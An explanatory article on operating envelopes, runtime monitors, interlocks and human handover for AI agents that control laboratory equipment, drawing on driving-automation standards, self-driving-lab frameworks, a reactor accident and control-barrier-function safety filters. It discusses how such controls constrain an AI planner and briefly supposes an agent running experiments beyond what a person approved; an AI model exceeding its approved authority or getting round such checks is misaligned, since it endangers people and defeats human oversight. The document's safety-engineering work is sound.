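# Operating limits and human handover for AI agents that control laboratory equipment

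## What an operating envelope and a handover mean in a laboratory

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses its own next actions and carries them out through software tools. In a laboratory, these tools can be instruments that let the agent take physical actions, such as heating a reactor, moving a robot arm, pumping a solvent or starting a measurement. Automation goes furthest in a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones, often overnight with nobody in the room.

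An operating envelope is the set of stated conditions under which an AI agent may act. Engineers also call it the operational design domain, or ODD. When the conditions no longer hold, the agent should either bring the equipment to a safe state or hand it over. A handover is the transfer of authority over the equipment from the agent to a named person. It is complete only when that person has accepted, so an unread alert on their phone is not enough.

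AI agents need a written envelope because older laboratory practice relied on people to notice danger and respond to it. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, points out that traditional safety rules assume someone is present who can step in. A trained chemist recognises the early signs of a runaway reaction, one whose own heat makes it go faster, and acts on them. Without the chemist, somebody has to build that recognition into the equipment and the software. The paper calls the central difficulty the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", meaning that a well-formed command can still be dangerous to carry out.

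### From the model to the machine

Suppose an agent wants a reactor at 80 °C. The request passes through a chain that looks roughly like this in most set-ups:

1. The AI model produces text. Part of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments (here "set temperature" and "80").
2. Orchestration software receives the call, checks its form and perhaps its permissions, and passes it on.
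3. A device driver translates the request into the commands that this particular make of instrument accepts.
4. The instrument controller, a small computer inside the instrument, stores 80 °C as its set-point. It then reads a thermometer over and over and adjusts the heater's power to match.
5. The actuator, in this case the heater, changes something in the world. Pumps, valves and motors are actuators too.

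Sensor readings travel back up the same chain, and the model sees only what the layers below pass to it.

The controller in step 4 can keep running without the agent. If the model crashes or the network drops, the reactor normally stays at its last set-point, and a pump keeps pumping. Losing contact with the agent doesn't stop the equipment unless someone has added a timer that shuts it down.

An interlock is a hardware or low-level software device that blocks or stops an action whatever the agent commands. It usually sits between the controller and the actuator. A typical one is an over-temperature cut-out with its own sensor and its own switch in the heater's power line. A cut-out set to 120 °C opens at that temperature whether the cause was a bad plan, a driver bug or a person who typed an extra zero. But it doesn't take into account which chemicals are in the vessel, so it won't open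 at 80 °C even if that is already too hot for them.

Where a limit sits in the chain determines who and what it constrains. A limit written into the model's instructions works only as far as the model follows them. A limit in the orchestration software constrains every tool call, but not a colleague using the front panel or a second program that sends commands directly to the driver. An interlock constrains all of them. *Safe-SDL* simplifies the chain to three layers (an AI planner, an orchestration layer with a "safety kernel", and the physical hardware) and puts most of the enforcement in the middle one, with checks at the boundaries between layers. The design argument for this is that if the planner's output may be wrong, something else has to check it.

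### Where the operational design domain comes from

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from road vehicles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day, and whether certain traffic or road features are present. One of its examples is a truck that carries parts from a fenced seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on specified roads. The first version of J3016, from 2014, used the term "driving mode" instead, which SAE International later dropped because it was imprecise and left out many of the conditions that matter.

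Two details of the definition also apply to laboratories. First, a feature has a single ODD, however many variables it includes, and the feature works as designed only when the conditions on all of them are met at once. Second, a short lapse in one condition need not count as leaving the ODD. If a motorway feature requires visible lane lines and they fade for a moment, the system may continue by using a digital map or following the car ahead, and it requests help only if the lines stay hidden. A laboratory likewise has to decide whether an agent may continue when, for example, a thermometer misses one reading.

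J3016 also defines the levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full, with no ODD restrictions). At Levels 1 and 2, a driver supervises all the time. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when the system can't continue.

At Level 3 the system issues a "request to intervene" to a fallback-ready user, a qualified person who does not have to watch the road but must be able to respond. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then either drives on or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 4 the system reaches that condition by itself if nobody takes over, so a person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep.

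A car remains at Level 3 even if it can park itself on the hard shoulder when the shoulder is free, because it still needs its driver when the shoulder is blocked and so cannot guarantee the result. SAE International also treats driving and fallback as separate functions, so a system that can drive may be unable to perform the fallback. This distinction is easy to overlook in a laboratory, where an agent that has run a synthesis well a hundred times has given no evidence that it can shut one down halfway.

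A vehicle can also have a layer beneath both levels, which J3016 calls a failure mitigation strategy. If the Level 3 user never responds, or if a catastrophic fault disables the automated system, the vehicle itself may come to a controlled stop in its lane. This function is part of the vehicle rather than the driving system, much as an interlock is part of the instrument rather than the agent.

A manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International states that no set of tests can conclusively verify it. Level 3 specifies who is supposed to respond but doesn't indicate whether they will. For example, a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still, by definition, the fallback-ready user. J3016 imposes no requirements, though regulators have begun to build on its categories. Global Times reported in *China releases mandatory national standard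 for autonomous driving system safety* that China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on July 1, 2027, and covers when a minimum-risk strategy must start and how the vehicle must execute it.

The current SAE International text dates from April 2021. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the main change was clearer language on the distinction between Level 3 and Level 4. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent and is now under review. The German standards institute's project entry for the successor, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, gives August 2023 as the start of the work and a document number that marks a committee draft, so the wording may change.

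### Taking the idea off the road

Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, an article from a German applied-research institute, generalises the SAE definition of an ODD to any AI system and describes a trade-off in which a narrower ODD makes more automation feasible today. Driverless metro trains and robots in safety cages are highly automated because their surroundings are restricted. SAE International makes the same observation about airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, which have operated at Level 4 for decades.

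A laboratory's physical setting is more like the metro than the open road, with walls, a known inventory and instruments bolted to benches. But the chemistry inside keeps changing, because the point of much research is to try combinations that nobody has tried. A vehicle's manufacturer sets its ODD for a whole product line, whereas a self-driving laboratory is often assembled locally from several makers' instruments, so no single manufacturer can state the ODD of the whole.

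*Safe-SDL* borrows the concept of an ODD but gives it a stronger meaning than it has in SAE J3016. In *Safe-SDL*, the ODD marks the boundaries within which the AI's actions are "guaranteed to be safe". In J3016, it marks the conditions the system was designed for, and a badly designed system can still fail under those conditions. The SAE definition is more useful for reading evidence because it leaves open whether the system works inside its envelope.

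Some people who build these laboratories take the comparison with cars seriously. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective article posted as a preprint, compares the histories of self-driving cars and self-driving laboratories, with a focus on safety. The comparison provides useful vocabulary, but three of the assumptions behind the levels of vehicle automation don't hold in a laboratory.

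**The person may be far away.** A Level 3 driver sits behind the wheel. J3016 also allows a remote fallback-ready user, but that person must still be receptive to a request to intervene. The operator of an overnight laboratory run may be asleep at home or teaching in another building, and some tasks have to be done by hand at the equipment.

The working limit is where the agent must stop or hand over, and the hard limit is where damage or injury can begin. The time budget is the time between detecting a departure and the equipment reaching the hard limit. For example, a reactor might have a working limit of 90 °C, a hard limit of 120 °C and a temperature rising by 2 °C a minute. If the alarm goes off at exactly 90 °C, the time budget is (120 − 90) / 2 = 15 minutes, and if it goes off four minutes late, 11 minutes remain. A scientist who lives 25 minutes away therefore cannot be the fallback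 for this reactor. A runaway reaction would leave even less time because it speeds up as it heats.

In an unattended run, the equipment must therefore be able to reach a safe state without human help, at least for fast hazards, which is the Level 4 property. A person can still take over afterwards.

**Stopping laboratory equipment may be dangerous.** The safe state is the condition a system moves to when it cannot continue. For a car, that is nearly always standing still, but no single safe state suits all laboratory equipment. If a pump is feeding a reagent into a reaction that gives off heat, the sensible response to trouble is often to stop the feed and keep the stirrer and cooling running. Cutting all power removes the cooling while the reagent already in the vessel goes on reacting. If an incubator switches off, the cells inside die. A hot furnace with a ceramic tube may need to cool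 slowly, because fast cooling can crack the tube.

The safe state depends on the instrument and the stage of the procedure, and it may not last, for instance when a cooling bath slowly warms up. J3016 allows for some of this variation, since the right minimal risk condition depends on the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, and choosing it may involve weighing the risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. A Level 4 system may also delay giving control to a user who asks for it, for example until it has steered the vehicle safely out of a fast convoy with small gaps. Similarly, a robot arm holding an open flask should normally put the flask down before handing over control.

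An experiment can fail even when every machine is working within its limits. A liquid handler can dispense exactly 50 microlitres, well within its rating, into the wrong plate. Samples can thaw on a deck while the robot waits for a free instrument. No interlock trips in either case, and the data may look normal.

### Three kinds of limit

This last difference means that "the limits" of a laboratory agent are really several things with different owners.

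Some limits protect people and equipment, such as maximum pressures and temperatures, chemicals that must be kept apart, and zones a robot arm must not enter. Most of these come from manufacturers' ratings and safety officers. Many involve a single measurable quantity, so an interlock can enforce them.

Limits that protect samples and scientific validity come from the scientist who knows the experiment. They include the longest time a sample may spend out of the freezer, the date by which a balance needs recalibration, and the order of the steps. Hardware seldom enforces these limits. Software can check some of them, but violations of others show up only when somebody looks at the data.

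The agent's authority depends on what a person has permitted, not on physical limits. Before a series of experiments, a person sets the campaign limits by approving an objective, a set of methods and samples, and a number of runs. If the approval covers 40 runs with two solvents, a 41st run is outside the envelope even if it is harmless. Measurements such as temperature won't reveal the extra run, so the only way to catch it is to compare the agent's actions with a record of what the person approved.

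According to *Safe-SDL*, a laboratory ODD can encode equipment limits, chemical compatibility, exclusion zones for robots and the sequence of steps. This list covers the protection of people and equipment well and touches on validity. It omits limits on authority, although authority is where an AI agent differs most from an ordinary control program, which cannot decide to extend its own study.

The limits can also conflict. Opening a vent may save a vessel but spoil the sample inside it. Somebody has to write down beforehand which limits take priority, because there may be no time to ask.

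An exceedance is any departure from the ODD, whether in a physical quantity, a material, a procedure, the state of the sensors, or the staffing. A reactor at a steady 80 °C is in exceedance if its thermometer has failed, because nobody can confirm the temperature. A run that requires an on-call operator is also in exceedance if the operator's shift has ended and no one has replaced her.

### Specify, detect, transfer

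Three problems follow, and different evidence bears on each.

The people responsible must first specify the envelope. Standards and written specifications record what experts have agreed on. Formal models can also be used to prove that a controller stays in the safe set, meaning the states from which the available controls can still keep the equipment within its limits. Such a proof depends on how accurately the model represents the equipment, and neither a standard nor a proof can show that the envelope's list of conditions is complete.

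A runtime monitor is a component that detects, during operation, when the system has left its ODD. Its evaluation should measure how many exceedances it misses, how many false alarms it raises, and how late it responds. Tests of AI agents examine a related question, whether an agent respects a limit and stops when nothing forces it to. Good results on known faults do not show how well a monitor or an agent will handle a new fault.

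The transfer of control depends on people, so the evidence comes from experiments and accident investigations in which someone had to take over from automation, and from engineering designs meant to make this easier. Much of it concerns settings other than laboratories. Takeover times measured in seconds for drivers don't translate directly to a laboratory, where someone may need minutes to reach a fume cupboard. Published studies on real instruments and pilot reports can bear on all three problems at once, but runs in which nothing went wrong are weak evidence about handover because nobody had to take over.

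## How standards and laboratories write the envelope down

PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), from the British national standards body, BSI, was an early template for an ODD document. It contributed to an international standard, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023). BSI withdrew the 2020 text in March 2025, and PAS 1883, now titled *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to using the ISO standard.

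Both documents sort driving conditions into scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed features), environmental conditions (weather, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). They divide each group into attributes with permitted values. In one of BSI's examples, the vehicle may use motorways and A-roads but not minor roads, and it needs at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide.

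These attributes matter little in a laboratory, but the rules for specifying them do matter there. BSI requires a wind limit to give both an average over a stated interval and a gust value, which is the peak of a three-second rolling mean. A rainfall limit must state the time and area it covers. Similarly, a limit of "90 °C" is incomplete until it states where the temperature is measured and over what interval it is averaged. Readings from a probe in the liquid and a probe in the heating jacket can differ by many degrees, and a one-minute average hides a ten-second spike.

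BSI also requires anyone who permits a high-level attribute to comply with everything beneath it, listed or not. A laboratory that lists "organic solvents" as permitted has therefore approved diethyl ether, whose vapour can ignite on a hot surface.

Conditions can also depend on each other. BSI gives the example of a vehicle allowed 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. It warns that checklists are easy to fill in but tend to leave out such dependencies, which sentences can express ("In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]").

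Laboratories could use the distinction ISO 34503 makes between the ODD, the target operational domain and the current operational domain. The target domain covers the conditions the system will meet where it is deployed, and the current domain covers the conditions it is meeting now. For a liquid-handling robot, the ODD might include three plate types, the target domain the seven types in the store cupboard, and the current domain the plates now on its deck. ISO says the developer needs further measures to reduce the risk where the target domain is wider than the ODD.

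### From road attributes to laboratory conditions

The road documents leave out two things that a laboratory can't. BSI states that the human driver or dispatcher is not part of the ODD definition, and ISO puts the vehicle's internal condition in an informative annex. In a laboratory, the staffing and the state of the sensors belong in the envelope itself. A translation might have these headings:

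- Equipment ranges, such as temperature, pressure, speed and volume. The closest road attribute is the vehicle's own speed.
- Materials and incompatible pairs. Fifty chemicals make 1,225 possible pairs, so a list of forbidden pairs says nothing about the many that nobody has assessed. A list of permitted combinations is safer, though it slows down exploratory work.
- Geometry, meaning what fits into what and where a moving arm may go.
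- Order of steps. Road attributes mostly describe the present moment, but whether it is safe to open a valve may depend on whether somebody purged the line an hour ago.
- Sensor health: how old a reading may be, how far two probes may disagree, and when the last calibration expires.
- People present, by name or role, and how quickly they can reach the equipment.
- Network state. BSI asks for connectivity attributes only if the vehicle needs a connection to drive safely, and the same test works for an instrument.
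- Consumable budget, including whatever a safe shutdown would use up.

*Safe-SDL* writes each of its laboratory limits as an inequality on the system's state variables. This works well for a temperature limit, but it is harder to see how to write "a competent person is on site" as an inequality without reducing it to a badge reading.

### How much an agent may decide

A specification also has to state which decisions the agent makes. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) proposed an autonomy scale for large research facilities such as synchrotrons and neutron sources. Visiting teams at these facilities get 48 to 96 hours on an instrument and can't use much of that time to train an agent. *Safe-SDL* has its own scale for self-driving laboratories. Both scales run from 0 to 5, but the same number often means different things on each.

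| Level | Le Houx | *Safe-SDL* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual: a person does everything | Manual: a person is in control and the AI may advise |
| 1 | Scripted: the system runs a fixed sequence, whatever happens to the sample | Assisted: a person approves each step |
| 2 | Reflexive: feedback on simple signals, such as autofocus | The AI executes while a person monitors continuously |
| 3 | Heuristic: the agent interprets data and looks for chosen features inside an ODD | Bounded autonomy inside a strict ODD, with a person on standby |
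| 4 | Supervisory: the agent plans across samples and a person can veto | Extended operation with periodic human oversight |
| 5 | The system forms hypotheses and tests them without people | Full autonomy |

Le Houx's levels mostly measure how well the system understands its data, while those in *Safe-SDL* measure how closely a person supervises it. A scripted overnight scan in an empty building is Level 1 for Le Houx, but Level 1 in *Safe-SDL* requires a person to approve every step. The two also disagree about whether any system has reached the top level, Level 5. Le Houx cites A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, as a demonstration of it, while *Safe-SDL* considers it out of reach for present systems. A laboratory that claims "Level 3" should therefore say which scale it is using.

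Le Houx's Level 3 agent works inside an ODD made of permitted sample types, energy ranges and limits on motion. If the state of the experiment leaves that ODD, control reverts to a person. The ODD also includes a condition on the agent's own speed:

$$\tau_{\text{loop}} \le \frac{t_{\text{dynamics}}}{\kappa}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{loop}}$ is the total time to read the detector, move the data, interpret them and actuate the hardware, $t_{\text{dynamics}}$ is the time in which the sample changes appreciably, and $\kappa$ is a safety factor, usually at least 10. Suppose a crack grows at 1 micrometre per second and the experiment needs to resolve 100 nanometres. The crack covers that distance in 100 milliseconds, so with $\kappa = 10$ the whole loop must finish within 10 milliseconds. Sending one 100-megabyte image over a 10-gigabit-per-second network alone takes about 80 milliseconds.

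This kind of condition is useful because an agent can make the right decision too late. The fallback needs more work, because Le Houx describes it in two ways. In one place, a breach of the inequality returns control to a human, and in another, the system drops to passive Level 1 monitoring. No person can step into a 10-millisecond loop, so for fast processes only passive monitoring or an automatic safe state is practical.

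Le Houx separates passive agents, which analyse data, from active agents, which steer beams or move hardware. An active agent can drive a motor into a detector or lose the beam, which can damage the accelerator's magnets by thermal shock. The proposal therefore calls for a safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before anyone deploys a Level 4 agent on a high-value instrument. An agent would also have to pass a test in a simulated beamline before getting write access to the controls. The explicit demand for a safety case starts at Level 4, which is odd because a Level 3 agent already moves the same motors.

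In this scheme, the facility maintains hardware interlocks and is liable if they fail to reject an unsafe command. Le Houx also gives a formula that makes the user liable whenever the agent went ahead after the simulator had predicted the damage. The two rules can assign liability for the same collision to different parties. Such gaps are unsurprising in a single-author blueprint that no facility has yet tested.

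Under *Safe-SDL*, a system moves from Level 2 to Level 3 after a run of operations without an incident, typically hundreds, and falls back automatically after an incident. Even 300 operations without an incident are compatible with a true incident rate of about one in 100 at the usual 95% confidence level, and that bound applies only to similar operations.

### Files that software can check

Writing operating limits in a PDF does not enforce them when a system runs unattended. For road vehicles, ASAM, a standards association, publishes OpenODD, which lets engineers write an operational design domain (ODD) in YAML (a plain text format of names and values), a spreadsheet or a scenario language, and translate between them. Verification software can then check the file for contradictions or compare it with current conditions, though engineers usually have to translate the YAML into formal logic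 first.

Two laboratory standards can record part of an envelope. Under SiLA 2, which comes from a non-profit laboratory automation consortium, each instrument publishes its functions in a machine-readable file. The file lists commands, parameters and units, and can set constraints such as a minimum and maximum. If the file limits a temperature parameter to 120 °C and an agent requests 200 °C, the instrument's software returns a validation error and the heater does not respond.

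The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) builds on OPC UA, a communication standard from factory automation. It defines a common model of an instrument's sensors, controllers, programs, operating states and alarms, so supervising software can use the same method to check whether a centrifuge or a reactor is running or has aborted.

Both standards apply mainly to one device at a time. A heater's maximum in a SiLA 2 file normally reflects what its manufacturer knows, without the chemist's knowledge of the flask. Neither standard supplies the list of chemicals that must be kept apart or a record of who is on call.

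A digital twin, a software model that stays in step with the real equipment, can hold conditions that span several devices. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, describe VERID, a system that Google built around a liquid-handling robot. They encode container capacities, clearances, maximum agitation speeds and chemical compatibility as invariants, conditions that must stay true at every step. The procedure works like this:

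1. The agent submits a block of commands.
2. VERID copies the current state of the twin and runs the block on the copy, tracking volumes, pipette tips, positions and elapsed time.
3. If any step breaks an invariant, VERID rejects the block and the agent can revise it.
4. VERID checks an accepted block again against the live twin just before sending it to the hardware.

In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the command. The agent switched to mixing with seven tips, which span 63.0 mm, and the run continued.

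The results were wrong, though. The seven mixing tips had picked up a film of concentrated dye on their inner walls, and each delivered about 4.9 microlitres (41%) too much. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the correct amount, so it looked like the faulty one. The agent worked this out by running another experiment with a different tip left dry. The twin did not model the film, so every invariant held. The workaround for the limit that the twin did enforce had introduced the error.

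These tests show that the geometric checks can catch a real mistake. But they used only water and food dye, so they didn't test whether the chemical compatibility rules would reject a dangerous combination. Delley and colleagues also don't report how often the gate missed a bad command or blocked a good one.

### A heated, stirred vessel, written out

This example specification is for a closed one-litre glass vessel with a heating and cooling jacket. The vessel holds one reagent in toluene, and a pump slowly feeds in a second. The reaction gives off heat. The working limit is 90 °C and the hard limit is 110 °C. All the numbers in this specification are illustrative.

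| Condition | The agent may run if | How the laboratory checks it | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of contents | At or below 90 °C (hard limit 110 °C) | Two probes in the liquid, 10-second average | Stop feed and heater, cool fully, keep stirring, call the operator |
| Stirring | 200–600 rpm | Sensor on the shaft, not the commanded speed | Stop feed and heater, keep cooling |
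| Unreacted feed | At most 15% of the full charge; 25% if the contents are at or below 80 °C | Weight fed, compared with heat released | Pause the feed |
| Materials | Only the approved solvent and two reagents; no water or oxidiser connected | Barcodes, plus a person's check of the tubing | Do not start; if running, stop feed and call |
| Geometry | Lid closed, robot arm outside the vessel's zone | Lid switch, arm position | Stop the arm, pause the feed |
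| Order of steps | Cooling test passed and stirrer running before the feed starts | Log of completed steps | Keep the feed valve closed |
| Sensor health | Probes agree within 2 °C, no reading older than 5 seconds | Comparison in the controller | Respond as if above 90 °C |
| People | A named operator on site has accepted the shift and can arrive within 5 minutes | Roster and acknowledgement | Stop feed, cool to 25 °C |
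| Network | The controller has heard from the agent's software within 10 seconds | Timer in the controller | The controller stops the feed and cools |
| Consumables | Enough coolant for the run and one emergency shutdown | Level sensor | Do not start; if running, stop feed and cool |
| Authority | Run is one of the 12 approved, recipe unchanged | Signed approval record | Do not start; ask the approver |

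Only the first three rows resemble a conventional list of equipment limits. The last column matters as much as the second, because "shut down" would be a poor instruction for most rows.

The table has the weakness BSI describes, in that it doesn't show what happens when the conditions in two rows fail together, such as low coolant and a rising temperature. The laboratory could add these rules in BSI's sentence format: "For low coolant, we do not allow [feed]. For low coolant above 80 °C, we require [operator at the vessel]."

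### Where the numbers come from

The limits should come from a hazard analysis. In this example, the hard limit exists because toluene boils at about 111 °C and the glass vessel isn't built to hold pressure. The working limit depends on how fast the temperature can rise. If the heater jams at full power and warms the contents by 2 °C a minute, the 20 °C margin between the limits lasts 10 minutes. An automatic response that takes two minutes to stop the rise uses 4 °C of that margin, and a probe that reads 2 °C low uses another 2 °C.

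A jammed heater is the slow case. If cooling fails, the feed that has not yet reacted can go on reacting and heat the vessel from inside. Chemists estimate the highest temperature this would reach with

$$T_{\max} = T + X \, \Delta T_{\text{ad}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature when cooling fails, $X$ is the unreacted share of the full charge, and $\Delta T_{\text{ad}}$ is the temperature rise if the full charge reacted and no heat escaped. A calorimeter measures the last term. If it is 100 °C, then 15% unreacted feed at 90 °C leads to 105 °C, just inside the hard limit. With 40% unreacted feed at 80 °C, the result is 120 °C. The thermometer would have shown an unremarkable 80 °C until the cooling failed, so a temperature limit alone doesn't protect this vessel.

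The non-numerical rows tend to come from a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the procedure step by step and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than". Considering "no stirring" leads the team to the risk that feed collects in one place and then reacts all at once. Considering "other than toluene" leads it to the barcode check. The team writes down the causes, consequences and safeguards for each deviation. It can miss hazards that involve chemistry it doesn't know about.

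T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, lacked that knowledge. In December 2007 its reactor exploded, killing four people and injuring 32. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, published its report on the explosion in 2009.

T2 was making a petrol additive. In the first stage, sodium metal reacted with an organic compound in a solvent called diglyme. The reaction gave off heat, which the operators controlled with water in the reactor's jacket. On the 175th batch the cooling failed, and the system had no backup. Investigators later found in laboratory tests that above about 199 °C the sodium also reacts with the solvent, far more energetically. The company had not recognised this hazard. The reactor burst about ten minutes after the operator reported a cooling problem.

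Early full-scale batches had heated up unexpectedly, and the company had responded by changing the recipe and the cooling procedure. The investigators found no evidence that the company had ever carried out the HAZOP its own design work had called for.

A monitor that perfectly enforced T2's known limits would have raised the alarm when the cooling failed, as the operator did. A digital twin would have approved the recipe unless its model included the second reaction. T2 had also completed 174 batches, close to the sort of record that *Safe-SDL* would count towards more autonomy. But testing the actual mixture in a calorimeter before the first large batch, and heating it well past the intended temperature, could have changed the envelope.

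### What the law requires, and from when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the legal provision closest to handover. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. For the toluene vessel, a button that only cuts the power would not meet this requirement.

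Many research laboratories will never come under Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk if it serves one of a list of uses, such as recruitment, or if it is a product (or a product's safety component) that needs third-party assessment under certain EU product laws. Running a research reactor is not a listed use, although some diagnostic devices in clinical laboratories can qualify as products. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. That exemption may not cover an agent that optimises syntheses for research but also runs quality control for a factory, and it's not obvious how it treats an agent assembled from a general-purpose commercial model.

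The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amending law postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. As of October 2026, therefore, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies sooner, from 20 January 2027, and is more specific about envelopes. Where a machine's control system has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, the maker must ensure that the system keeps the machine within its defined task and movement space. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times. The regulation has its own research exclusion, for machinery specially designed and built for research and temporary use in a laboratory. A one-off rig may fit that description, but a commercial robot arm sold to hundreds of laboratories does not.

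Ordinary workplace law already applies to laboratories that use AI agents. Under the EU's Chemical Agents Directive of 1998, an employer must assess the risks and put preventive measures in place before starting new work with hazardous chemicals, whether a person or an AI agent chooses the experiments.

### What a written specification cannot show

ISO acknowledges that, in practice, no ODD definition will cover everything the system may meet, and it tells developers to build in a fallback for when the system leaves its ODD. *Safe-SDL* lists the kinds of incident that automated laboratories have reported, including overheated reactions, robot collisions and misidentified materials, and says that gaps in the ODD specification are among the typical findings. It gives no counts, so readers can't tell how often the ODD specification was at fault rather than the sensing or planning.

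For exploratory research, Le Houx offers a sensible partial answer: set limits on the instrument, not on the results. When a strange signal appears, the agent first checks that the beam intensity, detector and motors are all in their normal range. If they aren't, it treats the signal as a fault. A person stays in the loop for experiments that probe unknown failure modes. This approach works for a diffraction pattern, where a surprise wastes some beamtime, but in a reactor the unexpected result may itself be dangerous.

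A specification also does not show whether its conditions hold on a given night. The probe may have slipped out of the liquid, or the operator may have accepted the shift and then gone home. ISO 34503 and the original PAS 1883 both exclude detailed requirements for monitoring ODD attributes from their scope, so a laboratory that follows them still has to decide how quickly and reliably it needs to detect such changes.

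## Formal models of staying inside the envelope

A written limit of 90 °C doesn't specify how fast a reactor may heat at 85 °C. Control theory can answer that kind of question, and *Safe-SDL* applies it to the laboratory. The framework describes the laboratory at any moment as a state $x$, a list of numbers for temperatures, pressures, positions, stocks and progress through the procedure. Each condition of the ODD becomes a function of the state that must not be positive:

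$$c_i(x) \le 0, \quad i = 1, \dots, m$$

For the toluene vessel in the previous section, the 90 °C working limit becomes $c(x) = T - 90$. Other examples in *Safe-SDL* are a pressure of at most 80% of the vessel's rated burst pressure and an oxygen level below 50 parts per million for work that needs an inert atmosphere.

### Inside every limit and beyond rescue

A state can satisfy all these inequalities when it is already too late to avoid breaking one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car meets the only constraint, which is not to hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time.

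A heated vessel can be in the same position. Suppose a jacket heats the contents, whose temperature rises each minute by a tenth of the difference between the two. The jacket can cool by at most 5 °C a minute. If the jacket is at 130 °C and the contents are at 80 °C, the contents are 10 °C below their limit of 90 °C. Even if full cooling starts immediately, they will peak at about 95 °C some seven minutes later.

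The safe set leaves out states like these. Engineers describe it with a function $h$ that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside:

$$\mathcal{S} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$$

For a car at distance $d$ from the wall, with speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$, a suitable function is $h = 2ad - v^2$. The constraint is only on position, but the safe set also depends on speed and maximum braking. Similarly, a partly blocked cooling line shrinks a reactor's safe set even though the reactor's written ODD does not change.

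*Safe-SDL* draws this distinction too, but its worked reactor example uses $h = T_{\max} - T$, which only restates the temperature limit. This function defines a valid safe set only if the cooling can overcome the heating at every temperature up to the limit.

### From a boundary to a rule for commands

In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo worked out when a system that starts inside a set stays there. Under some technical conditions, it stays exactly when $h$ is not decreasing anywhere on the edge, so $dh/dt \ge 0$ wherever $h = 0$. This condition is a poor rule for a controller because it allows full heating until the vessel reaches 90 °C and then requires the temperature to instantly stop rising.

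Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey a version that applies throughout the safe set:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $h$. A common choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, with a constant $\gamma > 0$. The margin $h$ can then shrink at a rate of at most $\gamma h$, which falls as the margin gets smaller. If it shrinks at the maximum rate, it follows $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, which approaches zero without reaching it.

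To turn this into a test of a command $u$, engineers need a model of how the state changes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

The term $f$ covers what happens without any command, such as heat loss, and $g$ covers the effect of the command. By the chain rule, $dh/dt = \nabla h \cdot f + (\nabla h \cdot g)\,u$. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if every state in the safe set has at least one available command that satisfies

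$$\nabla h \cdot f(x) + \big(\nabla h \cdot g(x)\big)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Any sufficiently smooth controller that always picks such a command keeps the system in the safe set.

A safety filter uses this inequality to correct an agent's command $u_{AI}$ as little as possible:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{AI}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the inequality above}$$

This is a quadratic program, meaning it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. If the agent's command already satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it.

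The filter needs no information about how the agent reached its decision. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the filter is therefore no harder to verify when the main controller is more complex, and that a new version of the controller doesn't require a new proof. This makes the method attractive for AI models, whose behaviour nobody can verify directly.

### The vessel with a filter

In the simplest model of the vessel, the command is the heating rate itself, so $dT/dt = u$. With $h = 90 - T$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ per minute, $dh/dt = -u$ and the barrier condition becomes

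$$u \le 0.1\,(90 - T)$$

At 80 °C the maximum heating rate is 1 °C a minute, so the filter reduces a request for 3 °C a minute to 1 °C a minute. At 50 °C the maximum is 4 °C a minute, so the filter leaves the same request unchanged. At 89 °C the maximum is 0.1 °C a minute.

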